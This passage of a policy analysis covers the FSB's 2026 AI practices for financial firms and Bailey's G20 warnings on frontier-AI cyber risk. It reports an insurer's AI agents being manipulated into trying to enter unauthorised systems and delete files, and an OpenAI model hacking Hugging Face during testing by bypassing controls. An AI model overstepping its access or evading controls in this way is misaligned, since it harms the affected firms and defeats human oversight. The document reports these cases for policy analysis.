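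Firms can also place people where there are fewer decisions to check. A large international bank in the FSB's case studies already used AI to monitor more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. It would take about 2,800 people working an eight-hour day to look at each signal for one second. The bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to stop them, and its fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year from a year earlier, and the FSB credited the agent with helping.

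This arrangement works because the agent can only propose. A large life insurer tested AI agents that could act, DIGIT reported, and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Human approval at the end of the task would have come too late to prevent such attempts. The usual protection is to restrict what the agent can access, so that a deletion fails even if the manipulation succeeds, and to require a person's approval before any irreversible step. The insurer's experience also supports practice 11, since it discovered the weakness through testing rather than an attack.

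### Third-party risk

The advice on suppliers covers performance, transparency, data quality, concentration and business continuity. The FSB warned, for example, that a vendor may replace the model inside its product without adequate notice, so a bank that tested the old model no longer knows how the product behaves. It also warned that a vendor may use customers' data for purposes the bank never authorised.

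If the bank in the lending example rents its loan model, it could ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes, restricts the use of the bank's data and names the companies the vendor depends on. It could then retest the model after each change. For continuity, it could keep a simpler scoring method ready and practise switching to it, which would also show how long replacement takes. The FSB found in 2025 that supervisors lack that figure.

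A large bank may have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a small lender will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Most firms in the 2026 British survey already relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

### What respondents wanted changed

Industry groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, sent many of the comments. The FSB (2026) also listed technology companies and private individuals among the respondents.

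The Global Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for large banks and other capital markets firms, welcomed the draft. GFMA (2026) wanted the guidance to remain at the level of principles, without the practices or case studies becoming prescriptive. That concern is reasonable because a case study describes what suited one firm, and an examiner who used it as a checklist could push other firms into controls that don't fit their business.

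Stephen T, who responded as an individual, considered the practices well structured but proposed five additions for agentic AI, each meant to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". One was tested deactivation, which would have firms show that they can switch an agent off. An examiner can verify a shutdown test more easily than "appropriate" oversight. The FSB had written that people might find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy an agent's actions.

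Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the practices comprehensive and generally clear. But it objected that the FSB's overview of benefits and risks left out the large share of stock indices that AI-related companies now make up, and the possibility that spending on AI crowds out lending and investment elsewhere. Better Markets accepted that sound practices for firms could not solve these problems, but thought the FSB should acknowledge them.

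EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* asked the FSB to name the erosion of staff skills as a risk. EthicAI's business is assessing companies' use of AI, so it has a commercial interest in closer scrutiny, but the point is serious. A credit officer who has stopped reading company accounts will be worse at catching a model's mistakes, which weakens human oversight over time.

The FSB accommodated both sides by keeping the practices voluntary and flexible, as the industry wanted, and adding material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risk, according to DIGIT. The draft had already covered all four subjects, so the FSB developed its original approach rather than changing it. The final report also covers the loss of skills among staff, which was not in the draft's overview of risks. EthicAI may have prompted that addition, although other respondents could have raised the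 same point.

### Two limits on the practices

The FSB said in June that it did not intend the practices to establish an international standard, so its members' commitments on international standards do not cover the practices. Firms that follow the practices must still obey their own country's laws. In October, the FSB again described the practices as a flexible framework and not as binding standards.

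The other limit was that the FSB had not developed the practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, although it noted that some would help firms respond to them, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. The timing made the exclusion conspicuous. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* linked the consultation to growing concern about cyber security after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The draft described models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, leaving defenders less time to react. Practice 11 would help a bank rehearse for such an attack, but the practices mainly govern the AI a firm chooses to use, and a firm cannot control an attacker's model. DIGIT's account of the final report does not mention the frontier exclusion, so it is unclear whether the FSB repeated it.

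### The argument over voluntary guidance

Speed is the most practical argument for voluntary guidance. The FSB went from draft to final report in four months, and it plans to update the practices as AI changes. A binding rule would have taken far longer, since each country would have had to pass it separately, and it might have been outdated by the time it took effect. Voluntary guidance is also flexible enough for one document to serve both a global bank and a small insurer. That flexibility probably made it easier for members who differ on how much oversight AI needs to agree.

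Voluntary guidance can also influence firms more than its legal status suggests. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected the practices to influence supervisors and advised financial firms to compare their own governance with them. A bank that gets this advice from its lawyers may well follow it, especially if it expects questions from supervisors in several countries.

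Critics can reply that careful firms would have done most of this anyway and careless ones can ignore it. Phrases such as "where appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a firm has followed a practice. The FSB promised to monitor developments in AI, which is different from checking what firms do. The industry can also object that if supervisors start to enforce the practices informally, firms will face new obligations without the legal process that normally comes before a rule.

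Voluntary guidance is weakest where the danger comes from many firms making the same choice. Ten banks could each follow practice 12 carefully, compare the available suppliers and choose the most reliable one. If they all choose the same supplier, their individually defensible decisions create the concentration that the FSB fears. No bank can see how many others have chosen that supplier, and none has much reason to accept a worse product for the sake of the system. Only an authority with data from all ten could detect the problem, and it would need legal powers over the banks or the supplier to do much about it.

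## Bailey's 2026 warnings to the G20 about frontier AI

In a letter dated 28 August 2026, Bailey warned the G20 that the most capable AI models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more widespread, which would endanger even banks that use no AI. AI had been at most a minor subject in his earlier letters as chair. He gave it more attention after a single company announced what its new model could do.

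### AI in the earlier letters

Bailey did not mention AI in his first letter, in July 2025. In his October letter, which the FSB (2025) published alongside its report on monitoring, he gave it one paragraph near the end, after discussing slow progress on cross-border payments, gaps in crypto regulation and unfinished banking reforms. The AI risks he named came from financial firms' own adoption of the technology: dependence on outside companies, cyber risk and weak governance of models.

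Bailey wrote to G20 leaders in November 2025, before their Johannesburg summit. In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2025) highlighted payments, stablecoins and private credit, and did not mention AI. Private credit, which is lending by funds and other non-banks, had grown to an estimated $2 trillion. Bailey's April 2026 letter was mainly about the conflict in the Middle East, and he singled out government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit for closer monitoring.

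That order was defensible because investors already had large sums in bonds and private credit, and regulators knew how losses there could spread, while the FSB's evidence on AI was still mostly about what might happen.

### Mythos and the request for a briefing

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, some of them in "every major operating system and web browser". According to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, the company warned that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of the risks. The announcement mattered to finance because banks use the same operating systems and browsers.

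The FSB began gathering information about Mythos from its members that month, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tiff Macklem, the Governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials had "work to do" in judging how serious a risk the model posed compared with private credit and the energy crisis.

Bailey then asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's member finance ministries and central banks. The Financial Times reported the plan on 18 May (Reuters, *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, 2026). Two days later, an FSB official said that other AI developers were also welcome to engage (Figueiredo and Gerace, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*, 2026).

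It is unclear whether the briefing took place. The press reports described only a plan, and the FSB did not mention Anthropic in its public account of the Plenary's meeting in London on 1 June. Anthropic may have briefed members privately. The FSB depended on the company's cooperation because it has no power to demand information from an AI developer. Anthropic would also have been describing its own product, so officials had reason to want a second opinion.

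Plenary members named powerful frontier models and the Middle East conflict as the two new developments that had complicated the risks to the financial system. They thought such models might sharply increase cyber risk. They also warned that patching, the installation of updates that fix software flaws, could add to the problems if firms rushed it or did it badly.

Eleven days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban was temporary. Weeks later, Bailey called for international cooperation on AI threats and said that the Trump administration could not achieve its ambitions alone, according to AInauten's *Global cooperation needed to tackle AI threats, says Bank of England governor*.

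### How an attack could become a systemic problem

Bailey's two-page August letter reviewed the Middle East conflict and weaknesses in financial markets, then turned to frontier AI models, which he said were showing more autonomy, better problem-solving and "threat capabilities". He argued that they could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

Suppose an attempt to break into a bank takes a skilled team, costs $50,000 and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs $500,000 on average, so the attackers concentrate on large banks. If an AI model cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000 at the same success rate, each success costs $10,000 on average. Small lenders and little-known software suppliers become worth attacking too, and the same criminals can afford many more attempts.

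Bailey wrote that cyber risk could undermine confidence across the market "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". If 30 banks use the same payment software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try to exploit it at all 30. Even if staff at each bank respond well, they may have to wait for the supplier to write a fix. Depositors may then withdraw money even from banks that are still working, as the FSB had warned in 2024, and other banks may hesitate to send those banks payments.

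Bailey also argued that differences in countries' laws, cyber skills and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". For example, a well-defended British bank could lose a service because its supplier runs the software from a country that is slow to respond. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Bailey added that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models.

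Bailey seems to have ranked cyber risk above the other effects of frontier AI, but not necessarily above a crisis in the bond market. The press release that the FSB (2026) issued with his letter first covers government debt, private credit and high asset prices, then says that frontier AI has complicated matters further, and then calls cyber risk the most immediate concern. Some coverage made the warning sound broader than it probably was. For example, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) described AI-driven cyber risk as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

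### What Bailey asked of governments and firms

Bailey asked governments to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models around the world, leaving them to decide what to do. A government could, for example, require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or to give software companies early access so that they can fix flaws before criminals find them.

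He wrote that this "should in my view be a priority" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). The words "in my view" matter because the chair cannot commit the FSB without the Plenary's approval. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to get better at finding and fixing software flaws and at responding to attacks. He also wanted them to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This means starting again on empty machines, in case an attacker has corrupted everything installed on the old ones. He asked them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" as well. A bank's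 usual recovery plan may assume that its suppliers and competitors are still working, which would not be true in that scenario.

Faster patching shortens a bank's exposure to attack but leaves less time for testing. Suppose a bank normally tests an update for two weeks before installing it, but attackers can now exploit the flaw within two days. Waiting would leave the bank exposed for 12 days, while installing the untested update at once could bring down its payments. If many banks rush to install the same faulty update, they can cause the simultaneous outage they were trying to prevent. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned, Martin reported, that organisations will face greater operational risk if they cannot keep up with the faster pace of patching.

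A bank can ease the trade-off by installing an update on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready. It can also divide its network so that one flaw does not expose everything. Some specialists doubt that such established methods will be enough. In *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (2026), Ravi Nayyar welcomed official advice on the basics of cyber security but argued that organisations could not rely on basic risk management alone against frontier AI. Bailey's request for bare-metal recovery goes beyond the basics because it prepares for attacks that succeed.

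### AI share prices and borrowed money

The August letter contained a second warning about AI, which did not depend on criminals using the models. Bailey was worried that investors had paid high prices for AI-related companies, that a few companies made up much of the market, and that more of the money in share markets was borrowed. He was concerned about how the borrowing combines with the high prices and concentration, and wrote that the issue was "not simply that investors are borrowing more", according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026).

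Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which Bailey mentioned, show how this can deepen a fall. Anyone can buy these funds on a stock exchange, and they use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily gain or loss on a share or index. For example, a fund designed to double the daily return on AI shares might have $100 million of investors' money and $200 million of exposure to the shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the exposure shrinks to $180 million and the investors' money to $80 million. The fund now needs only $160 million of exposure to double the next day's return, so it must sell $20 million after prices have already fallen. Other such funds have to do the same, whatever their managers think the shares are worth.

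Hedge funds that have borrowed to buy the same shares may also have to sell if their lenders demand more collateral. Momentum strategies, which buy rising assets and sell falling ones, add to the selling.

Bailey also pointed to the growing investments that AI companies and large cloud providers make in each other. For example, a cloud company might buy a stake in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money renting the cloud company's computers. While AI is booming, the stake gains value and the cloud company's sales rise. If demand for AI disappoints, the cloud company loses money on its stake and revenue from its customer. An investor who owns shares in both companies is less diversified than it seems.

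Better Markets had criticised the FSB for overlooking the weight of AI companies in share indices, and Bailey at least raised the subject with ministers in his letter. This warning requires fewer new assumptions than the one about cyberattacks, because how forced selling works is well understood. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI shares are overpriced, since that depends on profits the companies have yet to earn.

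The two risks could also occur at the same time, since a serious attack on a large cloud provider might interrupt banks' services and set off a fall in AI shares. Bailey warned in the letter that a large shock, or several together, could trigger many weaknesses at once.

### Evidence for a system-wide cyber shock

There is good evidence for the first part of Bailey's argument, including Anthropic's statement about Mythos and several incidents in which models attacked real targets during testing. Martin reported that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had led to unauthorised activity against outside systems.

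In the best-known case, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fitzgerald reported that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in a blog post on the day the FSB published Bailey's letter. OpenAI said that, without proper safeguards, capable AI agents could now bypass technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. Bailey did not address the incident directly, but it supports his decision to cover the development of models as well as their release. The model did the damage during a test, so a rule on public release alone would not have prevented it.

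The evidence that firms share suppliers, including the 2026 British survey, is also strong.

There is much less evidence for the last part, in which attacks on many firms destroy confidence in the whole system. An intrusion at one technology company does not show that several banks could fail at once. Banks employ security teams, keep backups and can get emergency loans from central banks. An attacker would have to defeat enough of these defences at once, or disable a provider that the banks could not quickly replace. Most criminals want money and might have little interest in causing a general panic, although a hostile government might. Bailey was accordingly cautious, writing that frontier AI "may" have the ability to change cyber risk and "could" undermine confidence.

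That uncertainty is a reason to test the scenario, and preparing costs little compared with a banking crisis. But it also means a finance minister cannot use the letter to estimate how likely such a shock is or how much their country should spend to prevent it.

### How far AI also helps defenders

Attackers and defenders both want to find software flaws, so a model that helps one can help the other. If the maker of an operating system uses a model like Mythos first, it can fix flaws before criminals know about them. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises the finance ministers and central banks of seven large advanced economies, said AI can strengthen cyber defences but also increase risk. It encouraged financial authorities to work closely with AI developers.

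Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage probably depends on timing. After a defender finds a flaw, the supplier has to write a fix, and each bank has to test it and install it on every affected machine. An attacker needs only one machine that someone has missed. Banks with old software and small security teams are likely to be slowest, even if they have access to the best tools. Over several years, AI might leave software with far fewer flaws, but the first months after a powerful model appears could still be dangerous.

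The best argument for controlling how developers release models is that a delay gives defenders time, provided they can use the model and act on what it finds. The delay is less useful if another company soon releases a similar model without restrictions, which helps explain why Bailey wanted safe release "on a global basis".

Controls can also hurt defenders. The American order in June covered all foreign nationals, whatever their purpose, so a bank in London or Singapore that was using Mythos 5 to search its own systems for flaws would have lost that tool. Countries that each set their own restrictions could therefore protect themselves but leave foreign banks, which are connected to their own, more exposed.

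### Can finance officials influence model release?

Financial regulators can tell a bank to improve its backups, but in most cases they cannot tell an AI developer to delay a model. Even Britain's list of critical third parties includes no specialist AI developer. The US Commerce Department issued the American order on Mythos under export control law, and Bailey had no formal part in it.

Finance officials have indirect influence. Bailey wrote to finance ministers, who sit in the same governments as the ministers responsible for technology and trade. Central banks can explain how a software failure would affect payments and credit, which a technology ministry may not know. Financial firms are important customers of AI developers, and supervisors can ask these firms what their suppliers do about safety. None of this can replace a law on model release, but it could affect whether a government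 writes one and what it covers.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against such laws at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in early September. He advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than "theoretical and hypothetical harm", and said companies should be responsible for safety, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Nvidia profits from AI's rapid growth, but the argument has some merit. Rules based on imagined dangers can be expensive and miss the real ones, and AI is changing quickly.

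But waiting for actual harm is a poor rule for financial stability. The 2008 crisis showed how much damage a weakness can do when it is discovered only after it has spread. The Hugging Face incident also makes the danger less hypothetical than Huang's distinction suggests.

### The G20's response in Asheville and Bangkok

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, just after receiving Bailey's letter. They failed to agree on a joint declaration, and the United States issued a chair's statement instead. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) recounted that China objected to four of the statement's 17 paragraphs in disputes over trade imbalances, debt and energy routes. Kirton counted 41 commitments, only three of which concerned digital technology, and concluded that the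 finance ministers had largely left AI to the innovation ministers.

The statement was more optimistic about AI than Bailey had been. Kanth's *G20 ministers fail to agree on a unanimous communique* (2026) reported that the ministers called AI a general-purpose technology and said that economies which embraced its responsible development would set the pace of growth. They looked forward to the FSB's sound practices. They also highlighted AI's potential to improve cyber resilience, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). Neither Kanth nor CADE mentioned any commitment on releasing models safely, the step Bailey had called a priority.

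The innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, in the same state, and finished on 2 September. They agreed on the Carolina Principles, which encourage investment in research and the adoption of trusted technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). All G20 members, including China and Russia, supported the American-led approach. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, they favoured existing sector regulators over new AI agencies and supported rules aimed at demonstrated harms.

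This approach gives financial regulators a role within their own sector, but it is hard to reconcile with the protocols Bailey requested. No bank regulator oversees the release of general-purpose models, and the protocols would have to work before anyone was harmed. The principles are not binding, so a country could still adopt such protocols.

The American government supported some controls on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Asheville that more guardrails were needed to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*). He expected Presidents Trump and Xi to discuss AI policy when they met later that month. An agreement between the two might do more for the safe release of models than anything the FSB could publish, but it would address a narrower danger than the one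 Bailey warned about if it covered only terrorists and criminals.

Bailey's next letter came out on 12 October, ahead of the finance ministers' meeting in Bangkok. He now listed AI among the main risks, alongside volatile government bonds and private credit, Basar reported. The ministers met on 15 October and discussed the world economy, the financial sector and their work plans, according to a Chinese report by Yicai, *蓝佛安出席2026年二十国集团财长和央行行长第三次会议 并举行多场双边会见* (2026).

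The most practical step came from the smaller G7, whose finance ministers and central bank governors also met in Bangkok. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the next day that the group planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. They had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The exercises could show whether authorities know whom to call when several banks lose the same supplier, and who decides whether to disconnect it. But China, India and most other FSB jurisdictions are outside the G7, so its exercises would leave much of the cross-border problem untested. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
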